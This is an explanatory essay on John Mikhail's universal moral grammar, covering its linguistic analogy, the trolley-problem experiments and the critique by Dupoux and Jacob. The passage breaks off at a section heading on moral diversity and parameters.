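# John Mikhail's "Universal Moral Grammar" and the Critique by Dupoux and Jacob

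## What is a universal moral grammar, and why was one proposed?

Universal moral grammar (UMG) is the hypothesis that all humans share an innate system from which each person's unconscious moral rules develop. The name also refers to the research programme that studies this system using concepts from linguistics, especially Noam Chomsky's. John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher at Georgetown University, published the programme's best-known short statement, *Universal Moral Grammar*, in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in April 2007. Later that year, the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob argued in the same journal that the comparison with grammar explains little about morality. Two of Mikhail's allies, Susan Dwyer and Marc Hauser, replied in the journal in January 2008. Mikhail answered critics in later chapters and in a 2011 book, *Elements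 of Moral Cognition*.

Both sides assume a good deal of linguistics, and they use "grammar" to mean something quite different from the subject taught in school.

### Chomsky's grammar

English speakers often shorten "is" to "'s", saying either "Frank is foolish" or "Frank's foolish". But although they say "Frank is more foolish than Joe is", nobody says "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) give this example and point out that young children never make this mistake, although no one has taught them a rule or listed the exceptions.

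Most adults cannot state the rule, though four-year-olds apply it without effort. Even specialists can get it slightly wrong. Hauser and colleagues suggest that "'s" is too small a sound to stand alone, so another word must follow it. But speakers reject "I wonder where Joe's today", where another word does follow. A common account in linguistics is that "'s" cannot come directly before a gap, a spot where the sentence has dropped or moved a phrase.

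A grammar, in Chomsky's sense, is the system of rules behind such judgments. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he defined a generative grammar as a system of rules that explicitly assigns a structural description to each sentence. "Explicitly" means that the rules don't rely on the reader's good sense to fill any gaps. A structural description is an analysis of how the parts of the sentence fit together, including relations that often aren't visible in the words. For example, "I had a book stolen" can mean that someone stole a book from me, that I hired a thief to steal one, or that I had nearly got away with stealing one. Few people notice all three meanings unprompted, but they recognise them at once when someone supplies a longer sentence for each, which suggests that their grammar already provided the three analyses.

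Conversely, sentences that look alike can differ in their underlying structure. "I persuaded John to leave" and "I expected John to leave" seem to have the same structure. But "I expected a specialist to examine John" means the same as "I expected John to be examined by a specialist". If "persuaded" replaces "expected", the two sentences report different events, because I persuaded the specialist in the first and John in the second. Chomsky admitted that he had missed this distinction in two earlier sketches of English grammar. The general lesson, which Mikhail would apply to morality, is that people's judgments are evidence about the rules in their heads, and their own accounts of those rules may be wrong.

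This is why linguists in Chomsky's tradition separate competence, which is what a speaker tacitly knows, from performance, which is what the speaker says or understands on some occasion. Tiredness, distraction or a change of plan in mid-sentence can interfere with performance. Natural speech is full of false starts, and a linguist who treated every one as part of English would describe the language badly. Chomsky also insisted that a grammar describes the knowledge speakers draw on, not the steps by which they produce a sentence, which belong to a separate theory. Whether something so inaccessible counts as knowledge is disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes the view that speakers have such knowledge as widely accepted, though some object to it.

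Universal grammar, by contrast, is a theory of what a child brings to learning a language. A newborn may hear Italian or Chinese and must be ready to learn either. In the version that Hauser and colleagues describe, the child starts with principles, which hold for every language, and parameters, which are innate options that experience sets. Linguists have proposed, for instance, that one parameter governs whether verbs come before their objects, as in English, or after them, as in Japanese. These constraints make learning easier because they shrink the range of languages the child has to consider, but they also mean that no human language could fall outside that range.

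Chomsky set two standards for theories of this kind, and Mikhail adopted both. A grammar is descriptively adequate if it correctly describes a native speaker's competence, including which sentences the speaker finds acceptable or ambiguous. A linguistic theory is explanatorily adequate if it also shows how a child could have arrived at that grammar, rather than another, from the speech the child heard. The second standard is much harder to meet, because the innate equipment must be loose enough to allow every existing language and rich enough to explain how children learn any one of them so quickly. In 1965 Chomsky thought explanatory adequacy on a large scale was out of reach.

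### Rawls's comparison

The political philosopher John Rawls made the comparison with morality in 1971, in section 9 of *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls thought that describing a person's sense of justice requires a set of principles which, together with the person's beliefs about the circumstances, would yield the person's judgments. A list of judgments would not be enough, because the number and variety we are ready to make is potentially infinite. Rawls compared this task to the linguist's problem of describing our sense of what is grammatical, and cited the opening pages of Chomsky's book. Linguists had found that they needed theories that went far beyond the rules speakers can recite. Rawls expected the same in ethics, and saw no reason to assume that everyday precepts would describe our sense of justice or that "the more obvious learning principles" would account for it.

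Rawls also drew a distinction like the one between competence and performance. He thought moral theory should rest on "considered judgments", which are made in conditions where a person's moral capacity is likely to be displayed without distortion. He therefore excluded judgments made with hesitation, in fear or anger, or by someone who stands to gain from the answer.

Section 9 contains no theory of innate moral principles, and Rawls called its view of moral philosophy as a description of our moral capacity provisional. He also expected people to revise their moral judgments once they saw the principles behind them, a process that may end in what he called reflective equilibrium. He granted that a good linguistic theory might also change our sense of grammar, but he did not expect it to change much. In one remark in the first edition, he took the comparison further and likened the study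 of one person's sense of justice to the study of one person's sense of grammar, from which we should learn much about language in general. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) dropped the mention of grammar from this remark and wrote that an account of one educated person's sense of justice "might", rather than "would", give a good start towards a theory.

Philosophers were mostly unimpressed by Rawls's analogy. Thomas Nagel objected that whatever native speakers agree on is English, but whatever ordinary people agree in condemning is not necessarily wrong. Mikhail replied in his doctoral thesis on the analogy (Cornell, 2000) that Nagel had ignored the distinction between competence and performance, since people can agree because they all make the same performance error, in ethics as in language. This reply is fair, but it doesn't show that we ought to follow the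 principles in our heads, even once they are correctly described. Mikhail treats showing this as a further requirement on a moral theory, which he calls normative adequacy.

Demont (2013), in *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, objects that this distinction lets the same psychologists build the theory of competence and decide which judgments reflect it. If they discard whatever doesn't fit, the theory's predictions become trivially true. The danger seems real but avoidable if researchers apply Rawls's tests (was the person frightened, hesitant or self-interested?) before looking at the verdict, rather than calling an awkward result a performance error afterwards.

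### From an analogy to experiments

Mikhail had begun to develop the analogy into a psychological theory before finishing the thesis. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, a one-page conference abstract by Mikhail, Cristina Sorrentino and Elizabeth Spelke (1998), set out three questions modelled on Chomsky's: what moral knowledge consists of, how people acquire it, and how they use it. All three researchers were then in the department of brain and cognitive sciences at MIT.

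They proposed that judgments of permissibility resemble judgments of grammaticality in that they depend on how the mind represents an act, not on the surface features of its description. They drew the representation as an "act tree", a diagram adapted from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's work on how one action can generate another. They also distinguished the operative principles that produce a person's judgments from the express principles the person offers when asked to justify them.

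In three experiments, Mikhail and colleagues asked 125 men and women aged 18 to 60 whether various acts were permissible. The acts were drawn from versions of the trolley problem, in which saving several people means that one person dies. Men and women widely shared the same verdicts, which matched the predictions of the act trees, but their justifications varied widely. Participants were consistently unable to state the principles that their verdicts followed, and often seemed puzzled by how strong their intuitions were and how a small change of wording could shift them. The abstract gives no percentages, so the extent of the agreement is unclear, and a sample of 125 adults is weak evidence for a universal moral grammar.

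The gap between verdict and justification mattered because the leading tradition in moral psychology had relied on justifications. Jean Piaget, and later Lawrence Kohlberg, traced moral development through the reasons children gave. Hauser and colleagues compare this to studying a child's use of "'s" by asking the child why "Where Frank's?" is wrong. Other psychologists also distrusted justifications. Jonathan Haidt had described "moral dumbfounding", in which adults hold firmly to a verdict they can't defend, and concluded that emotion triggers the verdict and that reasoning mostly follows it. The proponents of moral grammar agreed with Haidt that moral judgment is fast and unconscious, but thought that it begins with an analysis of the act, its causes and its consequences.

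In the abstract, Mikhail and colleagues also argued that if people have no conscious access to some of their moral principles, no one can have taught them those principles explicitly. They proposed that the principles therefore grow out of an innate faculty. The first step is reasonable, but the second overlooks the possibility that children pick up rules they were never told by generalising from examples of praise and blame. Ruling that out requires a further premise about how little information the examples contain.

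The philosophers Susan Dwyer and Gilbert Harman also defended versions of the analogy around 1999, and Hauser, then a psychologist at Harvard, popularized it in his 2006 book *Moral Minds*. In *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, a commentary on Hauser and colleagues, Ron Mallon credits Dwyer, Harman and Mikhail with reviving the analogy. Mallon allows that it could be a useful guide to experiments even if it turns out to be weak, but its proponents wanted much more from it.

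### The programme of 2007

By the time of the article in Trends in Cognitive Sciences, Mikhail's three questions had become five:

1. What constitutes moral knowledge?
2. How do people acquire it?
3. How do they put it to use?
4. How does the brain physically realise it?
5. How did it evolve in the species?

Mikhail put the questions in this order because he followed the vision scientist David Marr, who had distinguished three levels at which one can study any system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves, including which outputs it gives for which inputs and why. The two lower levels concern the algorithm that solves the problem and the hardware that runs the algorithm. Marr held that researchers who start from the hardware rarely work out what it is for. Mikhail thought that moral psychologists were making this mistake by scanning brains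 and debating reason and emotion before anyone had said exactly which features of an act lead to which verdict. An answer to the first question would be a descriptively adequate moral grammar, and an answer to the second would bring explanatory adequacy.

Mikhail's programme rests on two arguments, one of which he calls the argument for moral grammar. People can judge whether an act is obligatory, permissible or forbidden (its deontic status) for an unlimited range of acts, including ones they have never encountered. Memory is finite, so they can't be looking up each verdict in a stored list. They can't be reading it off the wording either, since different descriptions may receive the same verdict and small changes may reverse it. Mikhail concludes that the mind must contain a moral grammar, a limited stock of rules, concepts and principles that can analyse a new act and assign it a status.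 David Hume used the same core reasoning long before Chomsky. He argued in the *Treatise of Human Nature* that because our duties are in a sense infinite in number, our original instincts cannot extend to each of them, and there must be some more general principles underneath.

This is a strong argument against a mental list, but it does much less to show what replaces the list. People can also tell whether endlessly many new objects are chairs, and a psychologist might explain that by the objects' similarity to remembered chairs, without any rules. A mind that compared each new act with remembered wrongs could likewise judge endlessly many new acts. To show that the system is like a grammar, Mikhail has to produce the rules and show that they predict people's verdicts better than similarity or emotion would, so his argument depends heavily on the trolley cases.

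The other argument is from the poverty of the moral stimulus. Children come to apply moral distinctions that nobody teaches them and that they couldn't infer from the few, ambiguous examples they meet, so at least some of the core of moral grammar must be innate. Mikhail uses "innate" to mean that the structure of the mind largely determines the form this grammar takes, although experience has to trigger and shape its growth.

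Mikhail also pointed to four kinds of initial evidence, of which the most telling comes from young children. Three- and four-year-olds use a person's intention to distinguish two acts with the same result, and they separate moral offences such as theft from breaches of convention such as wearing pyjamas to school. These distinctions are sophisticated for their age and hard to reconcile with the older view that small children judge acts only by their outcomes. But three-year-olds have already been scolded many times, often depending on whether they did something on purpose, so they may have learned from this that intention matters.

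Another piece of evidence is that every natural language seems to have words or phrases for "obligatory", "permissible" and "forbidden". The concepts may well be universal, but the common vocabulary could have arisen because every society has to issue orders and grant permissions.

Prohibitions on murder, rape and other aggression are likewise universal or nearly so, as are legal distinctions that depend on causation and intention. But "murder" means wrongful killing, and it is close to a truism that every society forbids the killings it considers wrongful. The legal distinctions are better evidence, because nothing in the meaning of the words requires a legal system to consider whether a death was intended.

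Finally, Mikhail cited brain imaging and studies of patients with brain damage, which had led some researchers to conclude that a fairly consistent network of brain regions is involved in moral judgment. This evidence bears on the fourth of the five questions but hardly at all on innateness. Reading also engages a consistent region of the adult brain, even though writing was invented too recently for that region to have evolved for it.

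Mikhail concluded that such findings lend "at least modest support" to the hypothesis. That seems about right for the claim that some moral concepts are common to all humans, but it is generous for the claim that they are innate, which has to rest mainly on the poverty of the stimulus argument.

Mikhail also left open how much moral grammars differ. If they vary as languages do on the parametric view, a child's upbringing would determine which of a few innate settings apply, perhaps for whose lives the rules protect or how bad a harm must be to count. Hauser and colleagues used parameters to explain the linguistics, but they too said that the analogy with morality does not depend on them. They said it would work with any theory in which universal, specialised computations limit how much cultures can vary.

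## How does Mikhail's model turn a story into a moral verdict?

Mikhail's model has three parts: deontic rules, structural descriptions and conversion rules. When someone reads a story about a possible act, the conversion rules turn the story into a structural description, which sorts the parts of the act into ends, means, side effects and wrongs. The deontic rules then assign the act a deontic status. Most of the processing happens during conversion, because the rules have to infer means, side effects and consent, which the stories rarely mention.

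### The rules

The most important deontic rule for the trolley cases is a ban on intentional battery. It forbids purposely or knowingly making harmful or offensive contact with someone, or otherwise invading their physical integrity, without their consent. The contact can be indirect, so steering a train into someone is battery, just as shoving them is.

The principle of double effect can excuse an act that this ban or another would otherwise forbid. If the act has both good and bad effects, it may be permissible when four conditions hold:

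1. The agent does not directly intend the forbidden act, either as an end or as a means.
2. The agent intends the good effects and only foresees the bad ones.
3. The good effects outweigh the bad ones.
4. The agent has no morally preferable alternative.

Mikhail also included a ban on intentional homicide and a "rescue principle", which requires people to prevent serious harm when they can do so easily, safely and without breaking other basic rules. Martin (2012) explains in *Against the Linguistic Analogy* that Mikhail ranked these rules, with the ban on homicide above the ban on battery, and the ban on battery above the rescue principle. Without a ranking, the model would give no verdict when saving five people requires committing battery.

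### Two cases, step by step

In the case called Bystander, a runaway train is about to kill five men. Hank can throw a switch and turn the train onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In Footbridge, Ian can save the five only by throwing a man onto the track, where the man's body will stop the train. Each act kills one man and saves five, but most people judge Hank's permissible and Ian's forbidden.

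The conversion rules first put the events in order. Hank throws the switch, the train turns, the five are out of danger, and then the train hits the man. Ian throws the man, the man lands on the track, the train hits him and stops, and the five are out of danger only after that.

Next the mind works out the causes, often from the meaning of a verb. "Throw the man" implies that Ian touches him and makes him move, even if the story never mentions touching.

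Three rewrite rules then mark effects as good or bad. A death is bad, preventing a bad effect is good, and preventing a good effect is bad. So the one man's death is bad in both stories, and saving the five is good. The last rule isn't needed here, but it would apply if somebody held Hank back from the switch.

Readers of the stories don't learn what Hank and Ian want. Mikhail proposed that readers presume an agent is aiming at the good effect. Anything on the causal path to that effect is then a means, and anything that branches off the path is a side effect.

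Finally, the mind looks for battery. It finds contact and presumes that the man hasn't consented, since people normally want to stay alive and nothing in the story suggests otherwise. Ian commits three batteries: he grabs and throws the man, he makes him hit the ground, and he makes the train hit him. All three are steps in saving the five, so Ian intends them as means and fails the first condition of double effect. Hank commits one battery, when the train hits the man on the side track. The five are already safe by then, so this battery is a side effect. The other conditions also hold, so the verdict is "permissible".

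Mikhail treated the man's death as a side effect even in Footbridge. Ian needs a body in front of the train, and his plan would work just as well if the man survived. This is why battery is so important to the model. If homicide were the only wrong in the story, Ian could claim that he never intended a wrong.

### Six cases

Mikhail's 2007 article gave results for six trolley cases. In each of them, the agent can save five men at the cost of one.

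| Case | What the agent can do | Batteries used as a means | Answered "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Throw a man into the train's path | 3 | 10% |
| Drop man | Throw a switch that drops a man from a footbridge into the train's path | 2 | 37% |
| Loop track | Turn the train onto a loop that rejoins the main track, where hitting a man will slow it down | 1 | 48% |
| Man-in-front | Turn the train onto the same kind of loop, where a heavy object will slow it down, but a man is standing in front of the object | 0 | 62% |
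| Collapse bridge | Throw a switch that collapses a footbridge into the train's path, with a man on the bridge | 0 | 68% |
| Bystander | Turn the train onto a side track where a man is standing | 0 | 90% |

In the first three cases, approval rises as the number of batteries falls. Drop man has no grabbing or throwing, and Loop track has no fall either. In the other three cases every battery is a side effect, and most people judge the act permissible.

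The rules don't fully explain this pattern. Under the principle of double effect, one battery used as a means is enough to make an act impermissible, so Mikhail needs a further assumption to explain why fewer people would approve of an act with three batteries than an act with one. Perhaps people are more likely to notice a violation when there are several. The rules also give the same verdict on Man-in-front and Bystander, but approval differs by 28 points, twice the gap between Loop track and Man-in-front. Something besides the distinction between means and side effects must be affecting the answers.

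Mikhail called these data preliminary, and Martin describes the sample in one of Mikhail's earlier trolley studies as modest. Sample size matters here because the comparison between Loop track and Man-in-front is the cleanest test of double effect. About 95 people would have to judge each case for a 14-point gap to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

### A much larger survey

*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), by Hauser, Cushman and colleagues including Mikhail, had far more participants. About 5,000 visitors to a Harvard website answered the relevant questions between September 2003 and January 2004. They came from 120 countries, but most were American. Each visitor judged four scenarios, but the main analysis used only the first answer so that one scenario couldn't influence the next.

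The first pair of scenarios resembled Bystander and Footbridge. Of the respondents, 89% said it was permissible for Denise, a passenger, to turn the train onto a side track, and 11% said it was permissible for Frank to shove a heavy man in front of the train. But these stories differ in several ways. Frank touches his victim, and he creates a new threat instead of redirecting an old one. The other pair removed these differences by having both Ned, in Loop track, and Oscar, in Man-in-front, only throw a switch. Ned's act was judged permissible by 56% and Oscar's by 72%.

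With about 2,600 first answers for this pair, the 16-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. On the scale that Hauser and colleagues used, the effect was 0.17, compared with 0.78 for Denise and Frank. So the means/side-effect distinction influences judgments, but other factors probably explain most of the difference between the classic cases.

When the same people judged both Ned and Oscar in one session, only 5.8% gave different verdicts. Hauser and colleagues thought that seeing two such similar stories together had pushed people towards identical answers. So they wrote again to people who had judged only one of the cases and had either forbidden Ned's act or permitted Oscar's. After an average gap of 20 weeks, 207 people judged the other case, and 33% of them had then permitted Oscar's act and forbidden Ned's. The percentage would probably be lower among the general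 public, because everyone in this group had already given one of the two answers that the principle predicts.

The survey also tested whether people could justify their judgments. The researchers used a lenient standard, counting a justification as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the two stories and claimed that the difference mattered. They coded answers from 597 people who had judged Denise's act permissible and Frank's impermissible. They discarded 267 that were blank or added assumptions, such as that a man's body couldn't stop a train. Of the remaining 330, only 30% were sufficient. The figure was 41% among people who had read moral philosophy and 27% among everyone else. For Ned and Oscar, 23 of 68 justifications were usable, and three of those were sufficient.

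This is good evidence that many people can't state the principle their verdicts follow. But the researchers excluded many answers, and someone who doubts that a body can stop a train may be giving an honest reason for their verdict. Cushman and Greene (2011) also cite evidence that people's justifications are sometimes more considered than early work on moral dumbfounding suggested.

### The dispute with Joshua Greene

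In 2001, the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the trolley verdicts: the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a strong emotional reaction, while the thought of pulling a lever does not. They called dilemmas like Footbridge "personal", meaning that the act is likely to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and that the harm doesn't come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. Their proposal grew into the dual-process theory, in which a fast emotional process tends to oppose the sacrifice and a slower reasoning process tends to favour it.

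Mikhail objected that Greene hadn't explained how people recognise the features of a personal harm in a story. Before anyone can react to such a harm, the mind has to work out who is doing what to whom, and Mikhail proposes that it does this with conversion rules.

He also argued that the distinction sorts cases wrongly, and his own six cases support this. Loop track and Man-in-front both involve deflecting an existing threat, so both are impersonal, but people judge them differently. Drop man and Collapse bridge both count as personal, but 37% approve of the first and 68% of the second. A surgeon who amputates a leg with the patient's consent also meets all three of Greene's conditions, and hardly anyone objects.

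Greene conceded a good deal, acknowledging, as Martin notes, that moral psychologists had largely ignored computational theory. He and his colleagues later studied "personal force", or force from the agent's own muscles, and found that it made an act seem worse only when the agent used the harm as a means. Mikhail's distinction therefore affects moral judgments, but it is not the only factor.

Other researchers were meanwhile undermining the original evidence, as Quinlan and Cohen (2025) recount in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*. In 2001, people who approved of a personal harm took especially long to answer, as if they had to overcome an emotion. A reanalysis in 2009 found that the delay came from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone rejected the harm. Greene largely accepted this and shifted the emphasis from personal and impersonal dilemmas to "utilitarian" judgments, which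 favour saving the most lives, and "deontological" ones, which rule out certain acts whatever the result.

Experiments have also challenged the revised version. In one, people gave a quick first answer to each dilemma and then a considered one. In 87.5% of the cases where the considered answer was to sacrifice one person, the quick answer had been the same, so slow reasoning rarely produced that choice. Another study, with more than 1,400 participants, found that neither time pressure nor a distracting task changed how often people chose the sacrifice.

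Quinlan and Cohen go further and argue that the usual tests cannot falsify the theory. Experimenters label a choice to save the five "utilitarian" and treat it as evidence of utilitarian reasoning, without checking whether the person reasoned that way. Their alternative, psychological value theory, has a single process in which people compare how much they value the lives at stake, with some random error, and features such as personal force bias them towards doing nothing. Quinlan and Cohen report that the model accounts for over 90% of the variation in the experimental data. But it doesn't seem to explain why pushing someone should create such a bias, so Mikhail could criticize it much as he criticized Greene.

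Greene, who founded the dual-process theory of moral judgment, accepts in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* that the dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks that studies of people with brain damage show distinct emotional and rational processes, and concludes that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision". The best known of these studies tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion, and found that they approved of sacrifices like the one in Footbridge more often than other people did.

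Accounts based on emotion and on moral grammar could both be partly right. Hauser and colleagues allowed that an analysis of the act and an emotional reaction might both contribute to a verdict, perhaps at different times. In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) likewise hoped that the dual-process model would become part of a larger account with many psychological systems. According to May et al. in *Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, the field has more recently moved towards theories of how people learn moral values from reward.

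### Do people have act trees in their heads?

Mikhail drew each structural description as an act tree, and proposed testing the trees against sentences that use "by" and "in order to." In these sentences, "by" introduces the means and "in order to" introduces the end. We can naturally say that Ian saved the five by making the train hit the man, or that he made the train hit the man in order to save the five. Both sentences are false of Hank, who saved the five by turning the train. If people accept and reject such sentences as a tree predicts, they probably represent the act roughly as the tree shows.

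Martin wrote in 2012 that, to his knowledge, no one had run the test systematically. Sydney Levine, Alan Leslie and Mikhail did so in *The Mental Representation of Human Action* (2018). Their first study used two classic moral dilemmas, and the answers supported the predicted trees. Some results were also surprising, and they followed these up in further experiments.

These experiments are the best direct evidence for structural descriptions, but they don't show whether people form the description before the verdict, which the model requires. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found in 2003 that people are more willing to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. So moral disapproval may influence how people describe an act, as well as result from that description.

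### What about everyone who disagrees?

In Loop track, 48% of people permitted the act, and in Man-in-front, 38% forbade it, which is hard to explain if everyone has the same rules. This is Martin's main objection. He estimates that only about 14% of people would give the verdicts Mikhail's rules predict in all four cases: Bystander, Footbridge, Loop track and Man-in-front. The estimate assumes that people are consistent, so that anyone who lets Ian throw the man would also let the others throw their switches. Nobody had tested this directly, and the true figure could be quite different.

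Mikhail replies that the minority's answers are performance errors, which a theory of competence doesn't need to explain. His reply depends on what he calls a "simplifying assumption" that the majority's answers are considered judgments.

Martin thinks the drawbacks of this are too great. A linguist who found native speakers split 52 to 48 over a sentence would conclude that it was too complicated to reveal much about grammar and drop it, rather than declare the 52% correct. But if Mikhail dropped Loop track and Man-in-front, he would lose his cleanest evidence for double effect.

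The problem is worse in the larger survey, where 56% of respondents judged Ned's act in Loop track permissible. If the majority's judgment always reflects competence, the principle of double effect gives the wrong verdict in the case designed to test it.

The judgment in Bystander is also less stable than a considered judgment is supposed to be. *Playing with Trolleys* reports that people's intuition in favour of diverting the train is rather weak and that they often revise it, so their answers to Bystander and Footbridge tend to converge on refusing the sacrifice.

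Mikhail could instead say that people rank the rules differently, with some putting the rule requiring rescue above the rule against battery. That would explain the disagreement without calling half the population mistaken, but Martin replies that it would give different people different moral grammars. The numbers better fit the more modest claim that using someone as a means counts against an act for many people but doesn't settle the verdict, because other considerations often outweigh it.

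The philosopher Shaun Nichols raised a more basic problem: rules can fit people's answers without causing them. Kepler's laws, for example, describe a planet's orbit but don't cause it. Psychological value theory illustrates the problem because it also fits people's choices but contains no rule about battery or double effect.

Mikhail's best answer is the comparison between Ned and Oscar. The stories differ little except in whether hitting the man is what slows the train, yet people's verdicts shift, so they must be registering that difference somehow. But they could do so without a rule about battery, for example by feeling worse when the victim's body is used to save others. A case involving consent might help decide between the two explanations. If the man on the footbridge had begged Ian to throw him, throwing him would not be battery on Mikhail's definition, but it would be just as gruesome.

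## What did Dupoux and Jacob object, and how were they answered?

Dupoux and Jacob accepted much of what Mikhail and Hauser had found. In a short report on the seminar that led to the critique (*Le langage et son acquisition*, 2008), Dupoux credits them with showing that moral intuitions don't reduce to simple emotions such as fear or disgust, because they take account of who caused what and who intended it. He also agrees that these intuitions are partly automatic, inaccessible to introspection and biologically determined. But he adds that they interact deeply with a person's beliefs, which depend on the person's social setting. He and Jacob thought grammar was a poor model for a capacity like this.

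In *Universal moral grammar: a critical appraisal*, Dupoux and Jacob argued that moral competence is not modular, that it does not have a hierarchical structure like that of a grammar, and that moral diversity does not rest on parameters that each culture sets.

Dwyer and Hauser replied in *Dupoux and Jacob's moral instincts: throwing out the baby, the bathwater and the bathtub*. Dupoux and Jacob responded with *Sounding the retreat?*, a title implying that their opponents were giving ground. Mikhail took no part in this exchange, but his later work bears on the same questions, and other philosophers have since defended each side.

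### Is moral competence modular?

A speaker's beliefs about the world have almost no effect on their judgments about grammar. Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense, yet English speakers can tell that it is grammatical and that the same words in reverse order are not. Nothing they learn about ideas or colours will change these judgments.

Moral intuitions seem much easier to change than grammatical ones. Rex (2016), in *Gramática moral universal*, a survey of the dispute, takes several examples from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. People who give up meat for moral reasons may come to find it disgusting, and the conviction seems to produce the disgust rather than the other way round. Attitudes to homosexuality, cruelty to animals and the role of women have changed quickly in some societies, and people's gut reactions have changed along with their stated opinions.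 People also argue one another out of moral views, whereas nobody argues a native speaker into accepting "Frank is more foolish than Joe's".

Defenders of moral grammar can easily accept some effects of belief on moral judgment. If Hank wrongly thinks the side track is empty, we judge him differently because we don't think he knowingly killed anyone. In Mikhail's model, such beliefs change the structural description of the act but not the rules.

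The vegetarian is a harder case, because she may have known all along how animals are killed. Perhaps she has decided that animals count as victims, but that is itself a moral belief. If she reached it by reflection, conscious reasoning has changed her intuitions, which has no obvious parallel in syntax.

Mikhail never relied much on modularity. In 2007 he called the rules of moral grammar only "possibly" specific to morality. In his 2011 book, he set aside the question of whether the mental operations behind double effect are modular. Kürthy (2019) quotes that passage in *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, a doctoral thesis that defends the linguistic analogy. So Mikhail's rules could be correct even if Dupoux and Jacob are right about modularity.

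Another question is whether any part of the system is specific to morality. Working out causes and intentions plainly isn't. As Rex points out, we can see whether a child dropped a ball or bounced it on purpose, though neither is wrong. Jacob and Dupoux (2008), commenting in *Developmental Psychology* on an experiment with infants, suggested that morality might rest on several specialised systems, "none of which is intrinsically moral".

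Shaun Nichols has shown how this might work for double effect. He proposes that people have a rule against killing, which applies whatever their own aims are, and a general ability to work out which action would have the best results. An act breaks the rule if the person intends a death, and it fails on its results if the harm outweighs the good or there was a better way to achieve that good. Only acts that pass both tests seem permissible. People would then judge roughly as the principle of double effect requires, without having that principle in their heads.

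Kürthy replies that Nichols's account still relies on a moral faculty, because a rule against killing is about as clear a moral principle as one could find. But a rule can be about morality without belonging to a special mental system, just as the rules of chess can be only about chess without our having a mental faculty for it.

Kürthy replies more convincingly that language also depends on abilities that serve other purposes. In 2002, Hauser, Chomsky and the biologist Tecumseh Fitch distinguished a broad language faculty, which includes such shared abilities, from a narrow one, which contains only what is unique to language. Moral psychologists could likewise look for a narrow moral faculty. The plan is reasonable, but proposing it means conceding that the contents of that faculty are still unknown. Linguists at least have detailed proposals about syntax.

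Dupoux and Jacob therefore have the stronger argument about moral judgment as a whole. The analysis of the act might still be modular, and their later work gives this some support. Knobe's finding about harmful side effects had suggested that the verdict influences the analysis. In *Moral evaluation shapes linguistic reports of others' psychological states, not theory-of-mind judgments*, Cova, Dupoux and Jacob argue that disapproval affects how people report someone's state of mind, not how they understand it. If so, people could work out what Hank intends before they reach a verdict on him, as Mikhail's model requires.

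### Does it have the structure of a grammar?

"The little boys' camp is on fire" can be about a camp for little boys or a little camp for boys. The words and their order are the same, but in one reading "little" belongs with "boys" and in the other it belongs with "boys' camp". Sentences are hierarchical because words form phrases, which form larger phrases. Mikhail's act trees are hierarchical too, since each act in them is a way of doing another.

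Dupoux and Jacob objected that moral judgment, unlike grammar, works in only one direction. A grammar connects sounds and meanings both ways, so a speaker can turn a thought into a sentence and a hearer can recover the thought. A moral judgment goes only from the description of an act to a positive or negative value, which they called a valence. In a passage that Rex quotes, they wrote that it would make "little (if any) sense" to go back from the valence to a description. If you hear only that Ian did something forbidden, you can't work out that he threw a man in front of a train. Rex describes language as a generative system and morality as an evaluative one.

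This argument seems to compare a moral verdict with the wrong thing. In Mikhail's analogy, the verdict corresponds to the judgment that a sentence is grammatical, which isn't reversible either. If you hear only that Joe said something ungrammatical, you can't work out what he said. A grammar is "generative" in Chomsky's sense because it assigns structures to sentences, not because it can produce them, and Mikhail's rules are meant to assign structures to acts in the same way.

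Kürthy instead suggests that deciding what to do and judging what others have done may draw on the same moral principles, just as speaking and understanding are different processes that draw on the same knowledge of language. That may well be true, but shared principles don't make moral judgment reversible. When Hank wonders whether to throw the switch, he already has the option in mind, and he evaluates it much as an onlooker would.

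Still, Dupoux and Jacob's contrast raises a problem for Mikhail. Rex argues that language may need elaborate rules because a hearer has to recover one precise meaning from a string of sounds that may be new. Someone judging an act only has to place it in one of a few categories, which a simpler system might be able to do.

Sterelny and the philosopher Jesse Prinz think the simpler system is pattern recognition. An expert birdwatcher can identify a species at a glance without being able to say how. Moral intuitions are also fast and hard to explain, but if identifying birds doesn't require an unconscious grammar, being fast and hard to explain can't be proof that moral judgment does. Prinz suggests that people learn that killing is wrong from standard examples, and are more tolerant of acts that look less like those examples.

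This would help explain why approval rises from Footbridge to Drop man to Loop track, even though Mikhail's rules forbid all three acts equally. Acts can resemble ordinary murder to different degrees, and throwing someone to his death resembles it more than flipping a switch does.

However, a mind that judges by pattern recognition still needs some way to represent the acts it compares. Kürthy points out, in criticising Greene, that harms come in endless forms and that there is no reason to expect them all to share a simple cue. A shove and a poisoned drink look nothing alike, while Ned's and Oscar's acts look almost exactly alike and differ only in the role of the victim's body. So even judging by resemblance requires something like Mikhail's structural descriptions.

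These descriptions aren't specifically moral, though. In Rex's example, we need the same sort of structure to understand that a child is cutting a lemon to make lemonade. Mikhail is probably right that people represent acts hierarchically, but this probably doesn't give morality a grammar of its own, as Dupoux and Jacob argue.

Even Kürthy concedes that moral principles need not be combinatorial, that is, build complex structures out of simpler ones as rules of syntax do. He defends only the weaker conclusion that moral judgment must depend on principles of some kind. Few of Mikhail's critics in linguistics or psychology would see that as a distinctive feature of grammar, since tax law also consists of principles that apply to an unlimited number of new cases.

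### Does moral diversity rest on parameters?

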